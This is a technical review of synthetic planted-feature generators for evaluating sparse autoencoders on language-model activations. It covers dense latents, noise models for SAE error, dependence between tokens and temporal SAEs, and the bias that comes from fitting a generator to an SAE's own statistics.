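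An SAE can save some of those places by using more latents. Two dense directions with equal spread normally need four latents, with two active at a time. The SAE could instead spread 16 latents evenly around the plane and activate only the one nearest the signal. That would reproduce 98.7% of the signal's variance with one active latent, and each latent would fire on only about 6% of samples. None would count as dense under the 10% definition, although the signal is present on every sample. The number of latents needed grows very quickly with the number of dimensions, so this would be practical only for small groups of directions.

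### Removing the dense part or giving it a separate path

No large recovery test seems to have added a term like Uh and varied its rank. The closest evidence comes from methods that change how an SAE handles real activations.

One is whitening, which rotates activations onto their principal axes, or principal components, and rescales them so that every direction has the same variance. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with and without it. The averages were:

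| SAE | Accuracy of classifying text from one latent | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 75.7% | 81.3% |
| L1 penalty, whitened | 81.2% | 77.2% |
| TopK | 75.4% | 83.7% |
| TopK, whitened | 80.9% | 79.4% |

The gain in classification is substantial, but it may have little to do with dense signals. Whitening weakens a strong dense direction but doesn't make it sparser, so the direction still takes up an active latent whenever the SAE reconstructs it. Sarawatula and Klindt also undo the whitening before they measure reconstruction error, so leaving out a dense signal adds as much error as it would without whitening. Neither score in the table measures how many latents are dense.

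They explain the gain with a simulation of two features in two dimensions, in which the sparsest description matched the true features only after whitening. Whitening makes the directions of two independent features perpendicular, but it can't do that for features in superposition.

Another approach is to remove the top principal components before training, but this would probably leave most dense latents in place. Sun and colleagues found that one pair of latents pointing in opposite directions usually reproduced most of the first component, while the other dense latents had only a small part of their length in the space spanned by the top five components. Changing the SAE's width or L0 did not remove the pair or create many more like it.

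A separate linear path would avoid having to choose the directions in advance. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) describes a "skip transcoder" for Pythia-160M, which adds a matrix multiplication alongside the sparse latents:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

The linear path improved the transcoder's predictions without lowering its interpretability scores. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models with and without such a path, which would allow a direct comparison.

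An SAE can't use an unrestricted linear path, because its input and target are the same and the path could copy the activation. The path would need a low rank, such as ten. In the example above, that would free the whole L0 budget for the sparse features. However, a rank-10 path can reconstruct any ten dimensions perfectly, whatever they contain, so training would use it even on data with no dense part. The path might then hide common sparse features that should have had their own latents. A test on planted data could check whether the path spans the columns of U or includes some of the sparse directions.

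### The case for penalising dense latents

Some researchers have treated dense latents as a fault to remove. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, point out that an ordinary L0 penalty depends only on the average firing rate. One latent that fires on half of all tokens costs the same as 50 latents that each fire on 1%, so nothing discourages dense latents as long as they improve reconstruction. They added a term that grows with the square of the firing rate. Up to a constant, a latent with firing rate p then costs

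p + p²/p₀

where p₀ is the rate above which the second term becomes larger than the first.

The researchers tested the penalty on JumpReLU SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model. The penalty largely eliminated dense latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse at the same L0. It also tended to improve interpretability scores when the researchers weighted each latent by how often it fired. In all the SAEs, latents that fired more often tended to score lower.

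The SAE may have divided the dense signals among more latents, so the small loss in reconstruction doesn't show that they were unimportant. With p₀ = 0.1, the new penalty is 12 for representing two dense directions with four latents and about 1.6 for the arrangement with 16 latents. The ordinary L0 penalties are 2 and 1, so the new penalty greatly increases the incentive to split the signal. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility and are unsure whether removing dense latents is the right aim.

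A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, which introduced the penalty, similarly objected that if dense latents are the basis directions of a dense subspace, splitting them could move the SAE further from the model's features even as interpretability scores improve. Sun and colleagues also think their results count against the penalty. Their removal experiment supports keeping at least some dense latents, but it can't show which are noisy sums of sparse features that a better SAE would separate.

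The choice also affects what later researchers can measure. McDougall and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with a version of the frequency penalty, which prevented high-frequency latents from forming, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. The absence of dense latents in those SAEs is therefore not evidence that Gemma 3 lacks dense signals.

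## Noise: random noise against the structured error of SAEs

Given the same text, a language model computes the same activation every time, apart from rounding, so the noise term ε in the generator's equation has no obvious counterpart in the model. The term therefore stands for whatever part of an activation isn't a sum of features.

Most generators leave out random noise. The 3,200-feature test has none, and neither does SynthSAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write of "superposition noise", but they mean interference, which the features fully determine. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) adds up three of 4,096 random directions in 128 dimensions and nothing else. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds one large constant to a single coordinate, but no random noise. Generators that do include noise usually make it Gaussian,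 drawn independently for each coordinate with the same variance.

### How much harm Gaussian noise does

Random noise of total length s in D dimensions has a standard deviation of only s/√D along any one direction. Explained variance includes the noise in all D directions, but reading a feature involves only one.

A synthetic dataset might have 5,000 features in 1,600 dimensions, with 16 active at a time, each with a magnitude of 1. The activations then have a variance of about 16. Noise of length 4 adds another 16, so an SAE that reproduced every feature exactly would explain only 50% of the variance. But along a single feature's direction, the noise is only 4/√1600 = 0.1, the same size as the interference from the other active features. Together they give an error of 0.14. With a cutoff of 0.6, there is one false alarm in about 18 samples across all 5,000 features, and 0.2% of firings are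 missed.

With enough samples, random noise should affect the learned directions even less, because noise that is equal in all directions averages out and doesn't pull a latent towards any one of them.

More generally, noise that makes up a share f of the variance multiplies the error in each reading by 1/√(1 − f), which is a 12% increase when f is one fifth. This increase can be harmful when the space is already crowded. With 400 dimensions instead of 1,600, noise of length 4 raises the false alarms at a cutoff of 0.7 from about one per sample to about 33.

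*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a much worse effect from noise added to the latents just before TopK selects among them. The noise made TopK select the wrong latents, which destroyed the reconstruction. Noise added to the activation is divided by √D before it reaches each latent, so it should change the selection far less.

### Gurnee's comparison with random changes

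In the 2024 post *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE error behaves like random noise. He ran two million tokens through GPT-2 small, replaced the activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstructions, and used KL divergence to measure how much the next-token probabilities changed. For comparison, he replaced each activation with a random point as far from it as the SAE's reconstruction was.

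SAE reconstructions moved the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as far as random noise of the same size, depending on the layer. Shrinkage didn't explain the gap, which was still more than twofold when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) confirmed the result but objected to the comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the model is more sensitive to changes in the directions that vary more. They therefore drew pairs of random vectors from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and used the difference within each pair as the direction of change. These changes affected the model's predictions about as much as SAE error did, although the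 match varied between layers. Differences between pairs of real activations gave similar results.

Gurnee's result is evidence against modeling SAE error as noise of equal size in every direction, but not against modeling it as Gaussian noise in general. Gaussian noise with a realistic covariance would have much the same average effect on predictions as SAE error.

SAE error may not have this covariance, however. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied ten language models in which a few activation coordinates take very large values on some tokens. In the middle layers, a single direction accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance but less than 0.3% of the SAEs' error. Noise that copied the covariance would be concentrated in the direction that SAEs reconstruct best. In GPT-2 small, this direction accounted for 97% of the variance. If Lee and Heimersheim's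 covariance included the tokens with these very large values, the similar effects on predictions may be partly a coincidence.

The same imbalance makes explained variance a poor guide to how much noise to add to synthetic data. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, but they explained 99.96% of the total variance, so noise set from that total would be close to zero.

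### How predictable the error is

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* raised the possibility that activations contain an unstructured part, because SAE error fell towards a constant rather than zero as SAEs got wider. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a control experiment on Gaussian noise, in which error fell as the number of latents to the power −0.04, compared with −0.26 on GPT-2 activations. At those rates, ten times as many latents would remove 9% of the error on noise and 45% on GPT-2. Error from a noisy part of the activations would therefore look nearly constant as SAEs got wider.

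Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the error itself. They used SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, recorded each SAE's error on about 247,000 tokens, and fitted linear regressions that predicted the error from the original activation. The regressions predicted 70–95% of the variation in the error's squared length. They predicted 15–72% of the error vector, averaged over coordinates, and less for wider SAEs and those with a higher L0. (As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out, an average over coordinates with different variances isn't the same as a share of the total error.)

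Engels and colleagues call the rest "nonlinear error". In the middle layers, at a fixed L0, it stayed about the same size however wide the SAE was, while the linearly predictable part shrank. Larger SAEs had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. New SAEs trained on each part of the error left 59% of the nonlinear part unexplained, against 54% of the linear part, and the latents for the nonlinear part were slightly harder to interpret. Both parts damaged the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size. A better search for active latents lowered the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

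They divide SAE error into three components: features the SAE hasn't learned, a dense part of the activation that no sparse dictionary can capture, and error that the SAE introduces. They suspect that the linear part of the error is mostly the first two and the nonlinear part is mostly the third.

### Structured error from data without noise

Simple planted data can produce both parts with no noise and no introduced error. Suppose an SAE reproduces its own features perfectly and misses others that carry a share m of the variance. Both groups are spread evenly over the same dimensions. The SAE's error is then the sum of the missed features, and the best linear guess at that sum is m times the activation. The guess predicts a share m of the error. The SAE and the guess together leave unexplained

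m(1 − m)

of the activations' variance.

Engels and colleagues ran nearly this experiment in an appendix. They summed random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 of 100,000 active at a time, and simulated an SAE by hiding some of the directions. They expected no nonlinear error because they had added no noise. Instead, the nonlinear error followed a parabola, the shape of m(1 − m), and was largest when they hid an intermediate number of directions.

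A narrow SAE on SynthSAEBench-16k should behave similarly. Chanin built a "perfect oracle" for the benchmark, an artificial SAE that returns the exact strengths of the first 4,096 features and omits the other 12,288. Such an SAE explains about 77% of the variance, by the earlier estimate. If the variance were evenly spread, a linear map would predict 23% of the SAE's error, and about 18% of the total variance would count as nonlinear error even though none of it is noise.

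This calculation also explains some of the differences between the two parts of the error. The nonlinear part equals (1 − m) times the missed features minus m times the learned ones. It contains more active features than the full error, some with negative signs, so it should be harder for a new SAE to reconstruct.

The nearly constant size of the nonlinear error is also less distinctive than it seems. A curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to SAEs for Gemma 2 9B puts the total unexplained variance at 31% with 16,384 latents and 22% with about a million. If missed features caused all the unexplained variance, the formula would give nonlinear error of 21% and 17%, a small decline for a 64-fold increase in width.

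Other causes leave different traces. The table gives the simplest case of each, with an otherwise perfect SAE:

| Cause of the error | Variance left unexplained | Share of the error a linear map predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Missed features, perpendicular to the learned ones | 23% | 100% |
| Missed features, sharing dimensions with the learned ones | 23% | 23% |
| Gaussian noise, equal in every direction | 23% | 23% |
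| Every activation shrunk by 10% | 1% | 100% |
| A circular feature covered by eight latents, one active at a time | 5% | 5% |

Predicting the error vector can give identical results for missed features and Gaussian noise, so it can't distinguish them. The circular feature leaves error that is almost entirely nonlinear, although its data contain no noise either.

The length of the error is more informative. Gaussian noise in 2,304 dimensions has nearly the same length on every token, and a linear map can't predict the small variation that remains. Engels and colleagues found that a linear map predicts 70–95% of the variation in the error's squared length, which rules out independent Gaussian noise as the main source of error. Their result also counts against missed features that fire independently, because a linear map would predict only about 2% of that variation in a generator the size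 of SynthSAEBench-16k with independent features.

Correlations between features can make the size of an SAE's error more predictable, even without added noise. Suppose half of all tokens come from computer code, and an SAE misses an average of 15 active features on code and 5 elsewhere, each with magnitude 1. A linear map that detected code perfectly would predict about 71% of the variation in the error's squared length. As in real SAEs, the error would be larger in some contexts than in others.

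### The error changes with the SAE

Noise in the activations would be the same for every SAE trained on them, but much of the measured error varies between SAEs. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training their SAEs and added it back afterwards. At the same L0, this cut the error in the other directions by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8–4.9% for the other models they tested. The error removed this way can't have been an unavoidable property of the activations.

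An SAE's error also depends on its training text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained on clinical text left less error in that domain than general-purpose SAEs for the same model, Gemma 2 9B, and the remaining error was less linearly predictable. This fits the idea that the general-purpose SAEs were missing features specific to clinical text. The training objective also changes how the error affects the model's predictions. Lee and Heimersheim compared ordinary SAEs with end-to-end SAEs, which learn to preserve the model's predictions instead of only its activations. The end-to-end SAEs generally had larger reconstruction errors, but those errors disturbed the predictions less.

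The error is also a biased sample of the features an SAE has missed. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) analyses which features the best possible dictionary can leave in its error. A feature that varies widely while the dictionary's latents are off can remain in the error. But a child feature such as "labrador" ends up partly in the latent for its parent, "dog", as in hedging, so the error contains only part of it.

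Some of the error may be a signal the model uses. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that an SAE with an L1 penalty recovers exponentially less of a signal as the signal is spread over more directions. Each component is too weak to survive the penalty. The lost signal would look like noise in the SAE's error even if the model used it.

An experiment on Gemma-2-2B hints that SAE error sometimes contains features. *what is the functional role of sae errors* describes a circuit of SAE latents and error terms that makes a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause. Removing the error terms destroyed the model's performance, and restoring a small group of latents from later layers fully recovered it. The error may have held an early form of those later features. A less interesting explanation is that removing the error terms damaged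 the activations, which prevented the later features from forming.

### What a better noise model would need

The evidence suggests two changes to Gaussian noise. It should vary more in some directions than in others, and its size should depend on the content of the sample. One way to write this is

ε = σ(c) · Lη

where η is ordinary Gaussian noise, the matrix L determines how much noise each direction gets, and σ(c) is a size that depends on which features are active. Making the noise larger on code, for instance, would mean raising σ(c) whenever a "code" feature fires.

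Changing L alone may have little effect on recovery. If the feature directions are random and unrelated to L, the average noise variance along a feature is still s²/D, however unevenly the noise is spread. Uneven noise becomes more damaging when it lies along the feature directions, or when a few directions contain so much of it that the SAE learns latents for them, as it does with low-rank dense signals. A realistic model would therefore need to specify how the noise is oriented relative to the features, which nobody has measured.

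Setting σ(c) and L to match the error of a trained SAE would also be a mistake, because that error includes features the SAE missed. A generator that already plants rare features would then include them twice, once as features and once as noise.

Another appendix experiment by Engels and colleagues comes closest to testing separate noise sources. They used a Gemma SAE's reconstructions as data, so that every sample was a known sum of latents, and passed them through the same SAE with some latents hidden. They added Gaussian noise either to the data, to imitate a dense part, or to the SAE's output, to imitate error introduced by the SAE. Their estimates of the two amounts of noise correlated strongly with the amounts added (0.98 and 0.90).

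That success contrasts with the parabola they got from random directions. The SAE's latents presumably overlap in a more orderly way, so that hidden latents occupy a partly separate space and a linear map can find them. Whether the split works on real activations depends on whether the model's own features are arranged more like the SAE's latents or like random directions. The added noise was plain Gaussian in both cases. No published generator seems to have added noise whose size depends on the active features and then measured recovery.

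## Dependence between tokens: independent samples against text in sequence

A generator that draws each sample independently can activate a cooking feature on one sample and a tax-law feature on the next. In real text, a topic, a language or a quotation usually lasts for many tokens, so the features that track it should also stay active. Nearly all planted-feature generators leave out this persistence. The omission matters less for standard SAEs, but it means researchers cannot use these generators to test SAEs that use context.

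### How strongly do tokens depend on one another?

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, measured this dependence in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They projected each activation onto the space spanned by the activations before it. With 500 earlier tokens, that space contained up to 80% of the variance.

That number probably overstates how predictable an activation is, because the projection chooses the best weights after seeing the current activation. If Gemma's activations varied equally in all 2,304 dimensions, even 500 unrelated activations would account for about 22% of the variance, and more if the variance were uneven. Lubana and colleagues also trained a network to rebuild each activation from earlier ones using a learned attention rule, which can't choose 500 weights freely for each token. It explained 29–40% of the variance.

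They also estimated how many dimensions the activations occupy at each position in a text. The number rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the tokens within each text. They take this to mean that later activations need more concepts. But the estimate measures how much activations at one position differ between texts, not how many features each one contains. In the plain generator with 5,000 features in 400 dimensions, the estimate would be about 370 whether each sample had one active feature or 16. The estimate might rise with position only because texts start out similar and then diverge.

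Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured persistence separately for each latent. They projected activations onto the latent's direction and compared the average projection when the latent fires, τ tokens after it fires, and over all tokens.

R(τ) = (average τ tokens after firing − overall average) / (average when firing − overall average)

R is 1 if the signal is still at full strength after τ tokens and 0 if it has returned to its usual level. The control text joined sentences from different documents, which kept each sentence intact but removed the shared subject between them. R fell more slowly in real documents than in the control, and the rate of decline varied widely between latents. Past latent activations also helped to reconstruct later tokens, but only when both came from the same document.

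This is good evidence that signals persist, but R tracks the signal along a direction rather than the firing of a feature. A short-lived feature could look persistent if its direction overlaps with the direction of a longer-lasting feature active in the same passages.

### The case for independent sampling

A standard SAE's training loss is an average over tokens, and the loss ℓ on each token depends only on that token's activation. Therefore

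E[(1/T) Σₜ ℓ(xₜ)] = E[ℓ(x)]

where T is the number of tokens and x is the activation of a token picked at random. Nothing in the loss compares one token with the next. Dependence between tokens therefore leaves the expected loss, and the dictionary that minimises it, unchanged, as long as the mix of features on single tokens stays the same. Researchers also usually shuffle the tokens before training, so the SAE never sees their order.

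Lubana and colleagues prove that because the loss and the sparsity rule add up over tokens, SAE training corresponds to a Bayesian prior under which latents at different positions are independent. They treat this as a flaw, since real activations violate that prior. But minimising an average doesn't require independent data. A survey of whole households can still give the right average income, even though incomes within a household are related.

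They also argue that SAEs assume the same sparsity at every position. Only TopK, of the usual designs, enforces this. If later tokens do have more active features, a generator of independent samples could imitate that by giving some samples more active features than others.

But standard SAEs seem to favour short-lived signals. When Lubana and colleagues split activations into slowly and quickly changing parts, the latents of standard SAEs had a similarity of 0.35–0.37 to the slow part and 0.54 to the fast part, on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, depending on the setting, 30% to 78% of the top-ranked latents got over half their activation from 30 tokens of the vocabulary. Those latents came from a search for reasoning features, so the range may not apply to latents in general.

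An SAE trained on shuffled tokens has no information about timing, so timing itself can't cause this preference. If slow and fast features had the same firing rates, magnitudes and geometry, the SAE would learn both equally well. The slow signals must therefore differ in some way visible on single tokens, perhaps by being dense. When Lubana and colleagues separated the part of each activation they could predict from context, its latent activations had an effective rank of about 20–30, compared with 390–410 for the rest. A generator could represent such a part with a few dense directions and still draw its samples independently.

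### Fewer effective samples

The defence applies to the expected loss, but an SAE trains on a finite number of tokens. Suppose a feature's firing follows a two-state Markov chain, so that its chance of firing depends only on whether it fired on the previous token. If the correlation between neighbouring tokens is ρ, the correlation between tokens k apart is ρᵏ. Adding up these correlations shows that n tokens are worth

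n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones for estimating the feature's firing rate. With ρ = 0.9, the 200 million tokens recommended for SynthSAEBench-16k carry as much information as about 10.5 million independent ones. Shuffling them doesn't help, because they are still the same tokens. Taking fewer tokens from each of many more texts does.

Even a 19-fold loss is harmless for a feature with a rate of 0.0005, because it raises the typical error in the estimated rate from 0.3% to 1.4%. But the rarest features in the 3,200-feature test would fire in only about 63 runs of ten tokens, and their error would rise from 4% to 17%.

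An SAE also has to separate each feature from the others, which depends on how often they fire together by chance. For two unrelated features, the relevant correlation is the product of their persistences. If both have ρ = 0.9, the product is 0.81, and 200 million tokens are equivalent to about 21 million independent ones. If the second feature changes independently from token to token, the product is zero and all 200 million count. A persistent feature is therefore much easier to separate from features that change often than from other persistent features.

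### Shared context makes features fire together

Persistent topics also affect which features occur together on a single token. Suppose 10% of tokens come from recipes, and two features fire only on recipe tokens, each on 20% of them, independently of each other. Each feature then fires on 2% of all tokens, and both fire together on 0.4%, compared with 0.04% if they were independent across all tokens. By the two-feature calculation for hedging, a latent for one would pick up about 0.18 of the other if the other had no latent.

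This is a reason to give up independent features, but the samples can still be independent. A generator can draw a topic for each sample and then choose features that suit it, much as Song and colleagues did with their clusters.

### SAEs that use context

Independent samples are no use for testing methods that learn from neighbouring tokens, because the neighbours contain no information about each other. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) proposed one such method in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. They assume that text comes from high-level variables, such as the subject, which stay nearly constant, and low-level ones, such as grammar, which change from token to token. They designed an SAE around this process but didn't simulate it.

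The Temporal SAE reserves 20% of its latents for high-level features. An extra loss term encourages these latents to be more alike on neighbouring tokens than on tokens from different sequences. On Gemma-2-2B, the SAE explained 75% of the variance, against 76% for BatchTopK, but its latents better predicted the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from.

The results depend on the timescale the experimenter chooses. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour, accuracy at identifying the question rose by 0.11, but accuracy on parts of speech fell by 0.10.

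The separation between high-level and low-level latents has also replicated only partly. Bhalla and colleagues measured smoothness by the largest jump in a latent's activation between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the model's activation. Lower scores mean smoother latents. Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs and got the opposite order on Pythia-160M:

| Model | Experiment | High-level latents | Low-level latents |
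|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Bhalla and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Luo and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Pythia-160M | Bhalla and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-160M | Luo and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.11 |

The two groups also weren't clearly separated by R, the persistence measure.

Temporal Feature Analysis, a method from Lubana and colleagues, predicts part of each activation from earlier tokens and applies an ordinary SAE to the rest, without reserving latents in advance. It reconstructs activations about as well as standard SAEs. The predicted part had a similarity of 0.75 to the slow part of the activations and 0.18 to the fast part. However, the predicted part is built from a weighted average of earlier tokens, so it should change slowly whatever features the model has.

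The Persistent SAE of Luo and colleagues learns a separate timescale for each latent. The latent's ordinary activation aₜ updates a running state hₜ, which the decoder uses for reconstruction:

hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ

The state follows the current token when λ is near 0 and changes slowly when λ is near 1. Most latents learned short timescales, but a small group learned long ones. Latents with higher λ also had higher R. A classifier using the slowest latents identified the current subject nearly as well as one whose latents were chosen using subject labels.

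The sparsity limit applies to a but not to h, so a latent can fire once and keep contributing to later tokens without counting toward the limit again. This could give the Persistent SAE an unfair advantage in reconstruction. But when Luo and colleagues restricted the state h to 20 active entries per token, the same limit as for the other SAEs, the Persistent SAE's reconstruction was still within the range of the standard designs.

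### Synthetic sequences without planted features

All three groups tested their methods on constructed text:

| Experiment | Sequences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lubana and colleagues | 50 short stories written by GPT-5, which also labelled the events | The predicted part was much more alike within an event than across events, while standard SAE latents differed even within events |
| Lubana and colleagues | 50 misleading sentences such as "The old man the boat", with 50 clearer versions | The predicted part linked words in nearly the same way in both versions, while SAE latents varied |
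| Lubana and colleagues | Walks of 500 steps on a 3 × 3 grid, with a word for each square | The predicted part reproduced the grid, and SAE latents did so only partly |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Unrelated passages joined together | Temporal SAE latents changed at the boundaries, though some kept firing in the next passage |
| Luo and colleagues | Exam questions on different subjects joined together | The slowest latents tracked the current subject |

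In each case, the experimenters knew something about the text, such as its subject or the position on the grid, but not which directions the model uses to represent that information. None of these tests can therefore measure whether dictionary learning recovers those directions.

### A minimal sequential generator

A generator could test recovery by giving each feature a persistence ρ as well as a firing rate p:

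P(on, if on at the previous token) = p + ρ(1 − p)

P(on, if off at the previous token) = p(1 − ρ)

Each feature is on at the start of a sequence with probability p, and the generator draws magnitudes and adds up directions as before. Each token, taken alone, then has the same distribution as in the plain generator, so any difference in results must come from the dependence between tokens. With p = 0.0032 and ρ = 0.9, a feature stays on for ten tokens on average and then off for about 3,100.

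Training one standard SAE on these sequences and another on independent samples would test the defence directly. Recovery should be the same for both if there are enough shuffled tokens. With fewer tokens, any gap in recovery should be largest for features that are both rare and persistent.

The generator could also show how much an SAE could gain from using context. In the plain generator with 5,000 features in 400 dimensions, interference has a standard deviation of 0.2. For a single token, the cutoff that makes the fewest mistakes is 0.73, which misses about 9% of firings. Given that a feature with ρ = 0.9 was on at the previous token, the best cutoff would fall to 0.41, which would miss only about 0.2% of the firings that continue. A real method would have to infer the earlier state, and if the interfering features persist too, it could repeat the same mistake throughout a run.

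An experimenter could test the Temporal SAE by planting slow and fast features with the same rates and magnitudes, then varying the share that are slow. This would show whether the reserved 20% of latents still recover the slow features when those make up 5% or 50% of all planted features.

For the Persistent SAE, the experimenter could compare each learned λ with the planted ρ, but the two may well differ. If the encoder detects a feature perfectly, λ = 0 reconstructs it exactly however long it lasts, whereas with λ = 0.9 the signal lingers after the feature has switched off. The main benefit of a high λ may be that it reduces the number of active latents needed, in which case the learned timescales would change with the sparsity limit even though the planted persistence stayed the same.

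## Generators built from SAE statistics, and the problem of circularity

A generator needs firing rates, magnitudes, correlations and angles. Nobody can measure these for a language model's true features, but they can be measured for the latents of a trained SAE. One way to make a generator more realistic is therefore to copy its settings from an SAE, or to build the activations out of the SAE's latents. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova et al., 2024) builds activations out of latents for an early layer of GPT-2 small.

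### Activations assembled from SAE latents

Giglemiani and colleagues encoded a real activation with an SAE, assigned its latent activation values to different latents, and decoded the result. A typical activation had about 21 active latents. The strongest accounted for about 49% of the total latent activation and the second strongest for about 10%, so one direction dominates these synthetic activations much more than it does those from most generators.

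The researchers had three ways of choosing the new latents:

- The random recipe picks any latents.
- The frequency-matched recipe replaces each latent with one of the ten whose firing rates are most similar.
- The structured recipe also matches angles. It picks a new top latent with a firing rate similar to the old one's and a cosine of about 0.42 with it, the average cosine between two real activations. It then picks each remaining latent to have the same cosine with the new top latent as the original had with the old one.

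They also drew points from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

To compare these with real activations, they used GPT-2. They moved a real activation step by step towards a target and recorded how far the model's final-layer activation moved. The final-layer activation typically moved slowly at first and then jumped. When the target was another real activation, the jump came about halfway there. The table shows the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of jump positions for synthetic and real targets (0 means identical).

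| Target | Gap, steps of fixed length | Gap, steps of 1% of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Random latents | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Frequency-matched latents | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Structured latents | 0.11 | 0.22 |

With fixed steps, the structured recipe comes much closer than the others to matching real activations. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that a real activation is more than a "bag of SAE latents". But the structured targets were closer to the starting point than the frequency-matched ones, which makes the jump come earlier. When each step covers 1% of the distance, random latents do slightly better than the structured recipe. (According to the paper's appendix, random latents do worse in this setting, but its table shows them doing better.) So this experiment gives little evidence that matching firing rates or angles makes the activations more realistic, beyond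 putting them at a realistic distance from one another.

A second experiment found a clearer difference. It pushed each kind of activation towards a Gaussian point and measured how far the activation could move before the final layer changed by a set amount. Real activations could move the furthest. Structured activations could move about as far as Gaussian points, and frequency-matched ones could move the least.

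SAE error can't explain most of this difference, because SAE reconstructions of real activations also tolerated small perturbations and were nearly indistinguishable from real activations when used as targets. The latents can therefore combine into a realistic activation if the right ones fire together. The recipes ignored which latents usually fire together, and even the structured recipe didn't closely reproduce the cosines among all the active latents.

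The natural next step would be to copy from the SAE which latents fire together, but latents don't combine as simply as planted features do. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that adding an adjective to a noun can switch off many latents that were active for the noun alone. The model's own features might change with context in this way, or the SAE might produce the effect through absorption, where a latent for the whole phrase replaces more general ones.

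### How a fitted generator inherits an SAE's faults

Write θ for the true settings of a model's features. What a researcher measures is

m = M(θ; width, L0, SAE design)

and a fitted generator uses m as if it were θ. Some of m comes directly from the experimenter's choices. For example, the average number of active latents is the L0 of the SAE, so the generator would plant that many active features whatever the model does.

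The four-feature absorption experiment gives a simple case of a fault becoming the truth. When the latent for the child C has fully absorbed the parent P, the SAE's statistics no longer match the true features:

| | True features | Features according to the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | P and C, perpendicular | P and (P + C)/√2, with a cosine of 0.71 |
| Firing rates | 25% and 5% | 20% and 5% |
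| Magnitudes | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1.41 |
| Firing together | C fires only with P | Never |

A generator that copied all of the right-hand column would produce the same activations as the original, but with a different answer key. On the original key, an SAE that learned P and C has an MCC of 1 and one with absorption has 0.85, while on the fitted key the scores are reversed. If the generator copied the firing rates but let the two features fire independently, about 1% of samples would contain P twice, which never happens in the original data.

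The size of the bias depends on the SAE. Bussmann and colleagues measured absorption rates of 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.05 for Matryoshka. If these rates approximate the share of firings that the parent feature's latent misses, a generator fitted to the BatchTopK SAE would make first-letter features fire about half as often as one fitted to the Matryoshka SAE.

Hedging distorts the angles. Suppose A₁ and A₂ are perpendicular features, and each makes the same 100 untracked features 10 percentage points more likely. By the earlier calculation, each latent picks up 0.1 of every untracked feature. The two latents then have a cosine of

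100 × 0.1² / (1 + 100 × 0.1²) = 0.5

The fitted generator would place two features 60 degrees apart when they are actually perpendicular, and leave out the 100 features that caused the overlap. A wider SAE that tracked some of those 100 features would give a smaller cosine between the first two for the same model.

In GPT-2, Giglemiani and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.29 between latents active on the same token. Two latents would need to share about 41 such untracked features to reach that value, so hedging alone probably doesn't explain it. But we can't tell from the latents how much of the 0.29 comes from hedging and how much comes from related features that really are close together.

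A good benchmark score doesn't guarantee that the angles measured from an SAE are right. Korznikov and colleagues trained nearly random SAEs that got the same RAVEL scores as ordinary ones. A generator fitted to a nearly random SAE would have nearly random geometry, while one fitted to an ordinary SAE would not, and the scores give no reason to prefer either generator.

### SAEs on random transformers

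SAE statistics may also be weak evidence of what a language model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In one kind of copy, they replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input.

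For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents and then used them to judge whether each latent fired on tokens marked in a text. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random transformers overlapped. Reconstruction measures were also similar. The gap in scores was wider in the smaller models, where random transformers scored lower.

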